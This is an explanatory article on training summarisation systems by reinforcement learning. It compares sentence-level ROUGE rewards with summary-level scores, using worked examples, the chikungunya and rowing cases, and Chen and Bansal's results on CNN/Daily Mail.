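# Sentence-level rewards and summary-level metrics in reinforcement learning for text generation

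## Summarisation as reinforcement learning, and how ROUGE scores a summary

Automatic summarisation produces a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one. Extractive systems copy sentences from the source, and abstractive systems write new ones. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained some of these systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program makes choices, receives a numerical reward for them, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that received higher rewards. The reward usually comes from ROUGE, a family of scores based on how many words and phrases a system's summary shares with a reference summary written by a person.

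Researchers usually judge a summarisation system by the ROUGE score of the whole summary, which is the target metric. Some systems are instead trained on a proxy reward, the ROUGE score of one summary sentence at a time, and can improve on it without improving equally on the target. How closely gains in the proxy match gains in the target depends on how the summariser makes its choices and how ROUGE counts matches.

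### The summariser as an agent

Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, built a summariser from two neural networks. The extractor selects sentences from an article one at a time. The rewriter, which the papers call the abstractor, compresses and paraphrases each selected sentence, and the rewritten sentences are joined to form the summary. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Summary Level Training of Sentence Rewriting for Abstractive Summarization*, kept this design but gave the extractor a stronger encoder, the pretrained language model BERT.

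In reinforcement learning terms, the extractor is the agent. Its state before each pick is the article and the sentences it has already picked, and an action is picking one more sentence. The policy, which maps states to actions, is a network that assigns a probability to every remaining sentence and zero to those already picked. During training, the training procedure samples the next sentence from these probabilities. The extractor isn't given a summary length, so both systems add a "stop" action to the same probability distribution. An episode runs from the first pick to the stop.

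A reward is a number that the agent receives after an action, and it may be zero for most actions. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Many systems discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. Bae and colleagues set γ to 0.95, so a reward two steps later counts for about 90% of its value. The main difference between the two papers is that Chen and Bansal reward each sentence as the rewriter finishes it, while Bae and colleagues base the reward on the score of the whole summary.

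Only the extractor learns in this way, because Chen and Bansal froze the rewriter during reinforcement learning. In preliminary trials, training the rewriter too had not raised the overall ROUGE score. Other systems have no rewriter. In *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) had their model score every sentence of the article, used those scores to draw a complete extract, and gave the model a single reward for it.

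### Why researchers do not train on ROUGE directly

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which needs a loss that changes smoothly with the network's parameters. ROUGE does not change smoothly. If a small adjustment raises the probability of a sentence from 0.30 to 0.31, the extractor will usually still pick the same sentences, so the number of matching words does not change and the gradient is zero.

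The usual alternative is maximum-likelihood training, which raises the probability the model gives to the correct answer. For an extractor, the data contain no correct answer, because people write reference summaries in their own words. Researchers therefore construct labels by searching for source sentences that match the reference well. Narayan and colleagues illustrate what this loses with a CNN article about the chikungunya virus reaching North Carolina. With sentences numbered from 0, the best extract in their list consists of sentences 0, 11 and 13 and has an average ROUGE score of 59.3 out of 100. Sentences 0 and 13 alone score 57.5, sentences 0, 1 and 13 score 57.1, and the sixteen best extracts all score at least 50. A model that learns by likelihood from the top extract gets no credit for choosing sentence 1, although replacing sentence 11 with it lowers the score by only 2.2 points.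 With ROUGE as the reward, the model gets nearly as much credit for that extract as for the best one.

Models that write word by word have a related problem, which Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Likelihood training always gives the model the correct preceding words, but in use the model has to continue from its own output, which may contain mistakes. Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021) add in *RewardsOfSum* that likelihood training counts a synonym as an error if the reference has a different word in that place.

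Ranzato and colleagues also measured how much training on the metric improves the score. Their models wrote a headline of about ten words from the first sentence of a news article. Likelihood training reached a ROUGE-2 score of 13.01, and their method, which starts with likelihood training and gradually shifts to reinforcement learning, reached 16.22. Part of that gain may come from correcting exposure bias rather than from the choice of reward. With BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation, as the reward, the same method reached 15.1 on ROUGE-2, so the choice of metric accounts for about one point of the three-point gain. Because each output was a single headline, there was no difference between scoring a sentence and scoring a whole summary.

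### The REINFORCE gradient and the baseline

The standard way round the missing slope is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It never differentiates the reward. It lets the model act, looks at the score, and adjusts the probabilities of the actions the model took. Without discounting, the gradient of the expected return J is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (R_t - b_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

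where θ stands for the network's parameters, π for the policy, s and a for the state and action at step t, R for the return from that step on, and b for the baseline. The term with the logarithm is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable. The bracket in front of it decides how far to move and whether to move forwards or backwards. ROUGE enters only through R, as a plain number, so it does not matter that it has no derivative. The expectation runs over every summary the policy could produce, which is far too many to list, and in practice researchers estimate it from one sampled summary per article or a handful.

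This estimate is noisy, and subtracting a baseline reduces the noise. If an article's possible extracts all score between 30 and 50, every return is positive without a baseline, so each update makes the sampled extract more probable, even when it is one of the worst. Better extracts are favoured only because their updates are larger, and that difference takes many samples to show. With a baseline of 40, sampling an extract that scores 35 immediately makes it less probable.

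Subtracting the baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, as long as $b$ does not depend on the action taken in that step. Averaged over the possible actions, the baseline's contribution is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. This is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero.

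The baseline can be obtained in several ways. Chen and Bansal, and later Bae and colleagues, train a second network, the critic, to predict the return from the current state. The return minus this prediction estimates the action's advantage. Parnell and colleagues use a simpler method that needs no extra network. Their baseline is the score of the summary the model produces when it always chooses its most probable word, and they subtract it from the score of a sampled summary. If the sampled summary scores higher, training raises its probability. If it scores lower, the standard method reduces its probability, but Parnell and colleagues make no update, to avoid penalising acceptable summaries.

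REINFORCE also needs a decent starting policy. Ranzato and colleagues could not get it to converge in a reasonable time from a random policy, with about ten thousand words to choose from at each step. An extractor chooses among far fewer sentences, but Chen and Bansal judged a random start infeasible there too. An untrained extractor picks irrelevant sentences, and an untrained rewriter produces text that scores poorly even when the sentences are well chosen. Both sentence-rewriting systems therefore train their two networks by likelihood first and then apply reinforcement learning, so the imperfect labels still determine where the search begins.

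### What ROUGE counts

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 as a package of several scores. ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words. For either score, let c be the number of units (words or pairs) in the candidate summary, r the number in the reference, and m the number that match. Matches are clipped, which means a repeated unit counts only as often as it occurs in the text with fewer copies. If "virus" appears five times in the candidate and twice in the reference, it counts as two matches.

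Precision is m/c, the share of the candidate that matches something in the reference. Recall is m/r, the share of the reference that the candidate covers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, and it simplifies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

In the right-hand form, each match adds 2 to the numerator, and each unit of the candidate, matching or not, adds 1 to the denominator.

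In the chikungunya article, for example, a sentence almost identical to one of the three highlights in the reference summary scores a little over half marks. The reference has 37 words, counting "mosquito-borne" as two. The candidate, sentence 13 of the article, has 15 words and differs from the third highlight only by an extra "The" at the start. All 15 words occur in the reference, because the second highlight contains a "the", so precision is 100%, recall is 15/37, or 41%, and ROUGE-1 F1 is 30/52, or 57.7 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. For ROUGE-2, the candidate has 14 word pairs and the reference has 36. Thirteen pairs match, all except "the virus", so F1 is 26/50, or 52.0.

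ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence instead of fixed units. This is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For "police arrest two men" and "police later arrest men", it is "police arrest men", so m is 3. Precision, recall and F1 then follow as before, with c and r counted in words.

Lin defined ROUGE-L in two versions. The sentence-level version treats each text as one string of words and finds the longest common subsequence of the two. For each reference sentence, the summary-level version finds the longest common subsequence with every candidate sentence, then counts the words of the reference sentence that appear in at least one of those matches. Suppose the reference sentence is "the storm closed two schools in Leeds", and the candidate has the sentences "the storm hit Leeds" and "two schools closed". The first matches "the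 storm Leeds" and the second matches "two schools", so together they cover five of the seven words. The sum of these counts over all the reference sentences is m.

The choice between the sentence-level and summary-level versions can change a score drastically. Suppose the reference is "Police arrest two men. The bridge reopens on Friday." and the candidate has the same two sentences in the opposite order. The sentence-level version can match only one of the sentences, because a common subsequence must keep the same word order in both texts. It matches at most five of the nine words, for an F1 of 55.6. The summary-level version matches each sentence with the identical one in the other text and gives 100.

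Software packages offer both versions under names that are easy to mix up. In Google's *ROUGE score*, a widely used Python package, "rougeL" is the sentence-level version and "rougeLsum" is the summary-level one. Hugging Face's wrapper around the same code uses the same names. The package splits sentences at line breaks, so if a user supplies a summary on one line and does not ask for sentence splitting, "rougeLsum" treats it as a single sentence and returns the same value as "rougeL".

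Lin uses "sentence-level" to describe a formula, which can also be applied to a text of ten sentences. The phrase has a second use that matters more for training: a sentence-level reward is a score computed on one summary sentence, whatever the formula. Bae and colleagues use different notation for the two formulas. They use the single-sentence version to find a source sentence for each reference sentence when they train the rewriter, and the summary version for the reward.

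Summarisation research has relied heavily on ROUGE. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, every paper that introduced a new summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 reported ROUGE, and 69% reported only ROUGE. The most common configuration was the F1 of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, a convention for which the survey finds no empirical motivation.

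### CNN/Daily Mail

Most experiments on sentence and summary rewards use one dataset. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) collected news articles from the CNN and Daily Mail websites, together with the bullet points that both publishers print alongside their stories. It used them to make reading tests, in which a name was removed from a bullet point and a model had to fill the gap from the article. Other researchers soon joined each article's bullet points into a reference summary.

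*Get To The Point* (2017), which introduced a much-copied abstractive model, reports that the standard version of the dataset has 287,226 articles for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,490 for testing. An article has 39 sentences on average, and its summary has 3.75 sentences, or 56 words and punctuation marks. Episodes are therefore short, but 39 sentences still allow 9,139 different sets of three. Copying the first three sentences of each article scores 40.34 on ROUGE-1, 17.70 on ROUGE-2 and 36.57 on ROUGE-L, slightly more than the paper's own best model. The confidence intervals are up to a quarter of a point either way, so a difference of a few tenths between two systems may be due to chance.

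### Sentences, summaries and readers

A claim that one summariser is better than another can rest on sentence-level scores, summary-level scores or human judgements. A sentence-level score compares one sentence of the output with the whole reference or with one of its sentences. A summary-level score compares the whole output with the whole reference in a single comparison. Narayan and colleagues, for example, collected human judgements by asking participants which of several summaries they preferred and by having them answer questions about an article after reading only a summary of it.

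A gain in one of these measurements does not guarantee a gain in the next. Sentences that score well separately may repeat one another in a summary, and a summary that readers would accept may share few words with the reference. *Get To The Point* gives the extreme example of an article on people-smuggling whose reference summary is "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". The alternative "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" is a valid summary but has a ROUGE score of zero.

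## Why the best individual sentences do not make the best summary

A sentence that scores well alone may add little to a summary, because other sentences already contain the words it shares with the reference summary or because it has too few matches for its length. A lower-scoring sentence may supply matching words that the others lack. ROUGE accounts for these effects only when it scores the summary as a whole, not sentence by sentence.

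### Two scores for the same extract

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Extractive Summarization as Text Matching*, define both scores for any set of sentences taken from an article. Let an extract S have k sentences. Sentence i has ℓᵢ words, of which mᵢ match the reference, and the reference has r words. Let m(S) be the number of matches when ROUGE treats the extract as one text. For ROUGE-1, the two scores are

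$$\text{mean sentence score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{2m_i}{\ell_i+r} \qquad\qquad \text{summary-level score} = \frac{2\,m(S)}{\ell_1+\dots+\ell_k+r}$$

The summary-level score is neither the sum nor the mean of the sentence scores. ROUGE clips repeated words, so the summary's match count m(S) can be smaller than the sum of the sentence match counts mᵢ. The denominators also differ, because the reference length r appears in every sentence's score but only once in the summary's score.

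Sentence-level and summary-level scores conflict when one extract has the higher mean sentence score and another has the higher summary-level score. A system that ranks extracts by mean sentence score will then choose the worse summary over the better one, which Zhong and colleagues call a "pearl-summary".

Suppose the reference has ten distinct words, and sentences A, B and C have six words each. All of A's words are in the reference. B has five of A's words and one that is not in the reference. C has the four reference words that A lacks and two that are not in the reference. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 1.

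| Extract | Words | Matches | Mean sentence score | Summary-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A+B | 12 | 6 | 0.688 | 0.545 |
| A+C | 12 | 10 | 0.625 | 0.909 |
| B+C | 12 | 9 | 0.563 | 0.818 |
| A+B+C | 18 | 10 | 0.625 | 0.714 |

A+B has the highest mean of the three pairs but the lowest summary-level score. Even B+C, which leaves out the best sentence, scores much higher.

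Now suppose an extractor has picked A and is choosing its next sentence. Picking B lowers the summary's score from 0.750 to 0.545 but receives a sentence-level reward of 0.625. Picking C raises the summary's score to 0.909 but receives a reward of only 0.500. Training on these rewards pushes the extractor towards B.

The reward is also a poor guide to when to stop. Without discounting, the rewards total 1.375 for A+B and 1.875 for all three sentences, because any sentence with at least one matching word increases the total. Averaging the rewards would create the opposite problem, since no extract can have a higher mean than the single best sentence.

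### What a sentence adds

The effect of one more sentence follows from the F1 formula. Suppose the summary so far has c words and a score of F, and the new sentence has ℓ words and brings Δm matches that the summary did not already have. The change in score is

$$\frac{2\,\Delta m - F\,\ell}{c+\ell+r}$$

Each new match adds 2 to the numerator, and each word of the sentence, matching or not, subtracts F from it. The score rises only if Δm/ℓ, the share of the sentence's words that are new matches, exceeds F/2. After A, that threshold is 0.375, so adding C raises the score, because two thirds of its words are new matches, and adding B lowers it, because none of its words are.

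For an empty summary, c and F are both zero, and the expression becomes 2m/(ℓ+r), the sentence's individual score. Scoring a sentence alone therefore treats it as the first sentence of the summary, when every match is new and extra words cannot lower an existing score. The individual score is correct for the first sentence added but can be wrong for any later one.

The same threshold appears in classification. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that a classifier with accurate probabilities maximises F1 by labelling as positive the items whose probability is at least half the best achievable F1. An item with a probability of 0.1 should therefore be labelled positive when it is the most probable item in its batch. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best expected F1 is close to 2/3, so the threshold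 is about 1/3 and the same item should be rejected. As with a sentence in a summary, whether an item helps depends on the rest of the set.

### Overlap

Sentence B fails because it matches some of the same reference words as A. Counted separately, the two sentences have eleven matches, one more than the number of words in the reference. Hirao, Nishino and colleagues (2017), in *Enumeration of Extractive Oracle Summaries*, show how to add such scores correctly for ROUGE recall. The recall of two groups of sentences together equals the recall of the first group plus whatever the second group matches among the reference units that the first left unmatched. Adding up individual recall scores can therefore overstate the recall of the summary but never understate it. Hirao and colleagues use this in their search for the best extracts, which can skip a branch if even the sum of the individual scores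 cannot beat the best score found so far.

Overlap also matters outside constructed examples. Many extractive systems skip any sentence that shares three consecutive words with a sentence already selected. Zhong and colleagues call the improvement from this simple rule on CNN/Daily Mail remarkable.

A more gradual remedy is to score relevance and redundancy separately. *A Study of Global Inference Algorithms in Multi-Document Summarization* defines one function for the relevance of each piece of text and another for the redundancy between two pieces. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, apply the same idea to current language models by generating several summaries of a document, splitting them into sentences and selecting a new combination. They point out that choosing sentences by their individual scores could repeat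 the same fact. Their general objective therefore adds the chosen sentences' scores and subtracts a penalty for each similar pair.

Pairwise penalties only approximate how ROUGE treats repeated words. If three sentences contain the same reference word, scoring them individually credits the word three times. Subtracting one for each of the three pairs then leaves no credit, although the summary should get credit once. Reducing redundancy also does not guarantee a higher ROUGE score. The summaries that Wang and colleagues selected scored higher than directly generated ones on measures of factual accuracy but lower on ROUGE. Their method scores sentences for relevance and factual support against the source document, without using the reference, so the lower ROUGE scores cannot be attributed to the redundancy penalty alone.

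### Length

Sentence scores can mislead even when the sentences in a summary don't repeat each other's words. Suppose the reference has 20 words and the summary already has a ten-word sentence whose words all match, for a score of 0.667. The next sentence could be either a five-word sentence whose words are all new matches or a 20-word sentence with nine new matches.

Scored alone, the long sentence has an F1 of 0.450 and the short one 0.400. But adding the short sentence to the summary gives an F1 of 0.857, while adding the long one gives 0.760. The long sentence has four more matching words than the short one, but also eleven words that match nothing. Those eleven words matter less when the sentence is scored alone, because its F1 is low enough for the four extra matches to outweigh them.

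This effect comes from F1, not from word matching itself. Extra words in a summary don't lower its recall, so they matter only when there is a length limit. Hirao and colleagues therefore define the best extract as the set of sentences with the highest ROUGE score within a word limit.

Length also complicates comparisons between finished systems. Sun, Shapira and colleagues found in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* that ROUGE F1 does not change in proportion to summary length, so plain F1 is a poor way to compare systems whose outputs differ in length. They propose dividing a system's score by the score of a random system with the same average output length.

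### Complementary sentences

C is the weakest of the three sentences in the first example, but it is the best one to add to A because it contains exactly the words A lacks. An extractor can select C by measuring how much each candidate would add to the current summary. This method can still miss the best summary, which may not include the sentence that scores highest on its own.

In another example, the reference has ten distinct words, numbered 1 to 10, and three sentences contain only those words. One contains words 3 to 8, another words 1 to 5, and the third words 6 to 10. The six-word sentence has the highest individual score, 0.750 against 0.667 for each of the others. An extractor that starts with it reaches 0.762 after adding one of the others and 0.769 after adding both. The two five-word sentences together, without the six-word sentence, match the reference exactly and score 1.

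Finding the best extract therefore requires a search over combinations of sentences. Schluter (2017) proved in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE* that this search is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a manageable time as articles grow. The proof starts from a network problem that is known to be hard. Given a network in which every point has three neighbours, the task is to choose a fixed number of points so that as many points as possible are either chosen or next to a chosen one. Schluter turns each point into a four-word sentence that lists the point and its neighbours, and uses the list of all the points as the reference summary. The extract with the highest ROUGE-1 score then solves the network problem.

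Real documents seem to be easier than the worst case. Schluter compared exact search with a greedy method, which adds one sentence at a time, on three datasets. When both methods aimed to maximize ROUGE-1, greedy search reached 50.5 on news articles, 64.1 on Wikipedia articles and 83.6 on court judgments, while exact search reached 49.9, 63.4 and 84.2. Greedy search could score higher because it could cut its last sentence to fit the length limit, while exact search had to use whole sentences. Even allowing for that advantage, the results suggest that choosing sentences one at a time need not lower the score much. It matters more whether the score for each choice takes the earlier choices into account.

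### The chikungunya article

An article about the chikungunya virus, used as an example by Narayan and colleagues, shows these effects in real text. Their table gives individual scores for the first 15 of the article's 31 sentences and for the best extracts. Each score is the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L F1, on a scale of 0 to 100.

Sentence 13 has the highest individual score, 54.5, followed by sentence 3 with 35.6 and sentence 0 with 21.2. An extract of these three sentences scores 54.2, slightly less than sentence 13 alone. The best extract replaces sentence 3 with sentence 11, whose individual score is only 13.4, and scores 59.3. Its mean sentence score is 29.7, compared with 37.1 for the three highest-scoring sentences. Narayan and colleagues point out that sentence 3 appears in none of the top five extracts.

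The reason is mostly length. Sentence 3 opens with the second highlight of the reference word for word, "Chikungunya is primarily found in Africa, East Asia and the Caribbean islands", then continues for another 34 words about the American health authorities' concern. Sentence 11 reads "Other states have also reported cases of Chikungunya". The ROUGE-1 counts below show what sentence 3 or sentence 11 would add to sentences 0 and 13, which together have 32 words, 22 matches and a ROUGE-1 score of 63.8. The counts use word stems, a common ROUGE setting, so "reported" matches "reports".

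| | Sentence 3 | Sentence 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 46 | 8 |
| Matches alone | 17 | 4 |
| ROUGE-1 alone | 41.0 | 17.8 |
| New matches after sentences 0 and 13 | 11 | 4 |
| New matches as a share of its words | 24% | 50% |
| ROUGE-1 of the three-sentence summary | 57.4 | 67.5 |

With the score at 63.8, adding a sentence helps only if more than 31.9% of its words are new matches. Of sentences 3 and 11, only sentence 11 passes that threshold. Overlap plays a smaller part. Sentences 0 and 13 already supply six of sentence 3's 17 matches, such as "virus" and "but", but sentence 3 still has far more new matches than sentence 11.

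If sentence 3 ended after "islands", adding it would raise the ROUGE-1 score to 81.5, well above the score with sentence 11. In a system with a rewriter, a sentence that is a poor choice to copy may therefore be an excellent one to shorten. The value of selecting a sentence then depends on what the rewriter does with it as well as on the other sentences selected.

The example also illustrates Bae and colleagues' point that matching each reference sentence separately does not always produce the best summary. Among the 15 sentences in the table, sentence 0 best matches the first highlight by ROUGE-1, sentence 3 the second and sentence 13 the third. Together, these three sentences form the extract that scores 54.2, about five points below the best one.

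The best extract by ROUGE is not necessarily the one a reader would prefer. Sentence 11's four matches are "reported", "cases", "of" and "Chikungunya", which correspond to words in a highlight about North Carolina's first case. But the sentence is about other states, which the reference never mentions. Sentence 3 says where the virus is mainly found, which is one of the three facts in the reference, but the best extract leaves that fact out.

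### When the two scores agree

For a summary of one sentence, the mean sentence score and the summary-level score are the same number. With several sentences, they still rank extracts in the same order if all the extracts have the same number of sentences, all the sentences have the same length, and no two sentences in an extract match the same occurrence of a reference word. In that case m(S) is simply the sum of the individual matches, and for k sentences of ℓ words each

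$$\text{summary-level score} = \frac{k(\ell+r)}{k\ell+r}\times\text{mean sentence score}$$

The multiplier is the same for every extract, so it changes the values but not the ranking. A+C meets these conditions. With k = 2, ℓ = 6 and r = 10, the multiplier is 32/22, and multiplying the mean of 0.625 by it gives the summary-level score of 0.909. For A+B, whose matches overlap, the formula would give a perfect 1 instead of the actual 0.545.

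News articles rarely meet these conditions. Their sentences vary widely in length (sentence 11 has 8 words and sentence 3 has 46) and often repeat names and facts. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the best extracts on CNN/Daily Mail did not have the highest mean sentence score.

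## Rewarding each extracted sentence separately

Chen and Bansal's system is the standard example of sentence-level training in summarisation. Its reward compares each output sentence with one reference sentence, whereas the rewards in the examples above use the whole reference. Chen and Bansal assume that a rewriter could produce each reference sentence from a single article sentence. Summarising then means finding those article sentences, in the right order, and shortening each one.

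### Labels and separate training

For each reference sentence, Chen and Bansal label the article sentence with the highest ROUGE-L recall, the one that contains the largest share of the reference sentence's words in the same order. They use recall to give the rewriter as much of the information as possible, since the rewriter can cut surplus words. In the chikungunya article, this rule labels sentence 3, because the surplus words after the second highlight don't lower its recall. But the best extract for copying leaves that sentence out.

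Maximum likelihood training teaches the extractor to pick the labelled sentences in the order of the reference. The rewriter is trained separately to turn each labelled sentence into its matching reference sentence. Because the labelling rule matches one reference sentence at a time, it can choose the same article sentence for two of them. Bae and colleagues instead choose labels by repeatedly adding the sentence that most improves the score of the whole extract.

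### The reward at each step

Reinforcement learning then updates the extractor. At step t, the extractor picks a source sentence $d_t$ and the frozen rewriter turns it into $g(d_t)$. The reward is the ROUGE-L F1 of this rewritten sentence against $s_t$, the sentence in the same position in the reference. If the reference has n sentences,

$$r_t = \begin{cases}\text{ROUGE-L}_{F_1}\big(g(d_t),\, s_t\big) & \text{if } t \le n\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } t > n\end{cases}$$

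Chen and Bansal use F1 here, not recall, because the rewritten sentence should be as concise as the reference sentence.

The reward for the stop action is the ROUGE-1 F1 of the complete summary against the complete reference. Chen and Bansal chose ROUGE-1 because it measures whether the summary contains all the important words. They consider ROUGE-L a better measure of fluency within a single sentence. Early in training, the extractor does not select the stop action, and the extra sentences receive no reward, which keeps the average reward low. The average rises quickly once the extractor learns to stop.

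Chen and Bansal's system, which later work calls "sentence-level", therefore already includes one whole-summary score. Bae and colleagues trained their own BERT-based model once with a sentence-level reward and once with a whole-summary reward, but they mention only the sentence matches when they describe Chen and Bansal's reward. A comparison with the original design measures the effect of replacing most, but not all, of a sentence-level reward.

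### Advantages of the design

Rewarding each extracted sentence separately makes credit assignment easier. If a four-sentence summary receives only one score at the end, a good second pick and a poor third pick get the same reward. With a reward for each sentence, the good pick can score higher than the poor one.

Freezing the rewriter protects fluency. Reinforcement learning on individual words can raise ROUGE while making the text less readable, as Paulus and colleagues found with a model trained on ROUGE alone. In Chen and Bansal's system, ROUGE affects which sentences the extractor picks but not how the rewriter words them.

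Treating sentences separately also saves time, because the rewriter can work on all of them in parallel. The system summarised the test set in 0.68 hours, compared with 12.9 hours for the model from *Get To The Point*.

### Correct sentences in the wrong position

The reward depends heavily on where a sentence appears. One of Chen and Bansal's sample articles reports that a lifeboat crew rescued the Oxford University women's rowing team from the Thames. The three reference sentences cover the team's training for the Boat Race, the recovery of their boat, and the wind that caused the choppy water. The trained system wrote four sentences. The table shows each one's reward, calculated with the formula, and its highest ROUGE-L F1 (from 0 to 1) against any of the three reference sentences.

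| Output sentence | Reward in its position | Highest score against any reference sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lifeboat institution rescues the team | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 2. Crew were training for the Boat Race | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| 3. Rowers return to Oxford's base | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 4. Lifeboat institution comes to the team's assistance | 0 | 0.30 |

Sentence 2 is nearly the same as the first reference sentence, but the formula compares it with the second, and the only word they share is "the". Sentence 3 has the same problem. Moving sentence 1 to the end would raise the total sentence reward from 0.47 to 1.66, while the summary's ROUGE-1 score would stay at 48.5 out of 100.

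Sentence 1 reports the article's main event, which the reference omits. One such sentence at the start shifts every later sentence out of position. The extractor has no access to the reference, so it can only learn to predict which facts the highlights are likely to include and in what order.

Sentence order matters to readers. Kwon and Lee (2025), in *OrderSum*, give an example in which a research team announces a cancer treatment, says that its effect on humans is unknown, and "despite this" attracts massive investment. If the last two sentences are swapped, "despite this" no longer refers to the uncertainty. To train a summariser to order its sentences, Kwon and Lee compute ROUGE-L on each summary as one continuous text, because summary-level ROUGE-L is not affected by sentence order. Chen and Bansal's reward is sensitive to order but measures it poorly. A summary can keep all the reference's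 sentences in the right order and still lose most of its reward if it has one extra sentence at the start.

### Overlap between sentences

Comparing each output sentence with a different reference sentence partly discourages repetition. If the second output sentence repeats the first, it earns little unless the first two reference sentences are also similar. But the sentence rewards are not reduced for words that earlier sentences already used. In the rowing summary, 12 of the 16 words in sentence 4 also occur in sentence 1, counting "'s" as a word. If the reference had a fourth sentence, sentence 4 would earn the same reward with or without sentence 1.

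Only the stop reward reflects the repetition. Adding sentence 4 lowers the summary's ROUGE-1 score from 0.55 to 0.49, which lowers the stop reward. Since sentence 4 receives no reward of its own, the return is higher without it.

The stop reward is less effective at discouraging redundant sentences while reference sentences remain. Suppose a summary scores 0.50 and a redundant sentence would lower the score to 0.45. With Chen and Bansal's discount factor of 0.95, the later stop reward is worth 0.43, so adding the sentence reduces the stop reward by 0.07. A sentence reward of 0.08 outweighs that loss, and sentence 2 of the rowing summary received 0.08 for sharing the word "the" with the wrong reference sentence.

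After the last reference sentence, discounting has the opposite effect and can discourage adding a useful sentence. When the summary scores 0.50, another sentence increases the return only if it raises the score above 0.526.

In Chen and Bansal's preliminary experiments, training the rewriter by reinforcement learning did not improve the overall ROUGE score. They think the most likely reason is that sentence-level rewards can add repetition across sentences. For example, including a person's name may help each rewritten sentence match its reference sentence, even if the previous sentence already gave it.

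To reduce the remaining repetition, Chen and Bansal add a reranker, which they use only after training. The rewriter produces five versions of each selected sentence. The reranker compares every combination, 625 for a four-sentence summary, and chooses the one with the fewest repeated word pairs, without using the reference summary. For summaries of more than five sentences, it uses fewer versions of each sentence to limit the number of combinations.

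In the rowing example, the reranker chooses shorter versions of sentences 1 and 4. It also replaces sentence 3 with "the sunken eight was recovered and returned to oxford 's base", which is identical to the second reference sentence. The summary's ROUGE-1 score rises from 48.5 to 60.4. However, the training reward for sentence 3 would fall from 0.20 to 0.12, because the formula would compare the new version with the reference sentence about the wind.

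### Results on CNN/Daily Mail

Chen and Bansal tested the extractor alone and with the rewriter. They also reported METEOR, another word-overlap metric, which counts synonyms and paraphrases as matches.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 | 22.21 |
| Extractor alone, before reinforcement learning | 40.17 | 18.11 | 36.41 | 22.81 |
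| Extractor alone, after reinforcement learning | 41.47 | 18.72 | 37.76 | 22.35 |
| Extractor and rewriter, before reinforcement learning | 38.38 | 16.12 | 36.04 | 19.39 |
| Extractor and rewriter, after reinforcement learning | 40.04 | 17.61 | 37.59 | 21.00 |
| Extractor and rewriter, with reranking | 40.88 | 17.80 | 38.54 | 20.38 |

Reinforcement learning raised each of the full system's ROUGE scores by about one and a half points. Reranking added almost another point on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L but only 0.19 on ROUGE-2. Chen and Bansal found these gains statistically significant. The final system scores higher than the first three sentences of the article on all three ROUGE measures, but by only 0.10 on ROUGE-2.

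The sentence rewards may not account for all of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the system extracted a fixed number of sentences, which Chen and Bansal tuned on the validation set. Afterwards, the extractor could choose a different number for each article, and it received a summary-level reward for stopping. Chen and Bansal give this reward as one reason for the improvement in the extractor alone.

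The gain also depends on the baseline. A simpler extractor, which scores sentences without predicting their order, reached 39.30 on ROUGE-1, 17.02 on ROUGE-2 and 36.93 on ROUGE-L when combined with the rewriter, without reinforcement learning. The reinforced system scores only 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than that. Chen and Bansal suggest that the simpler extractor may have been easier to train because it did not have to learn an order that word-overlap metrics ignore.

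METEOR did not always rise with ROUGE. For the extractor alone, reinforcement learning raised all three ROUGE scores but lowered METEOR from 22.81 to 22.35, contrary to the paper's statement that it improved every metric. Reranking also raised all three ROUGE scores but lowered METEOR, from 21.00 to 20.38. One possible reason is that the summaries became shorter, since METEOR gives recall more weight than precision and so penalises missing content more than extra words.

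Rewriting did not consistently help either. After reinforcement learning, the extractor alone scored higher on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 than the full system with reranking, but lower on ROUGE-L. Bao and Zhang (2021), in *Contextualized Rewriting for Text Summarization*, note that earlier rewriters had generally not improved on the ROUGE scores of extractive systems. They point out that a rewriter given only the selected sentence can't add details from elsewhere in the article. In one of their examples, the person who found worms on the snow is called "a biology teacher" in the selected sentence and named in another. Their own rewriter takes the whole article as input, and without reinforcement learning it raised the ROUGE-1 score of their extractor's summaries from 41.04 to 43.52.

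### Readers' judgements

Chen and Bansal also compared their final system with the model from *Get To The Point* on 100 test articles. For each article, three crowd workers saw both summaries and judged which was better, or whether they were equally good or bad.

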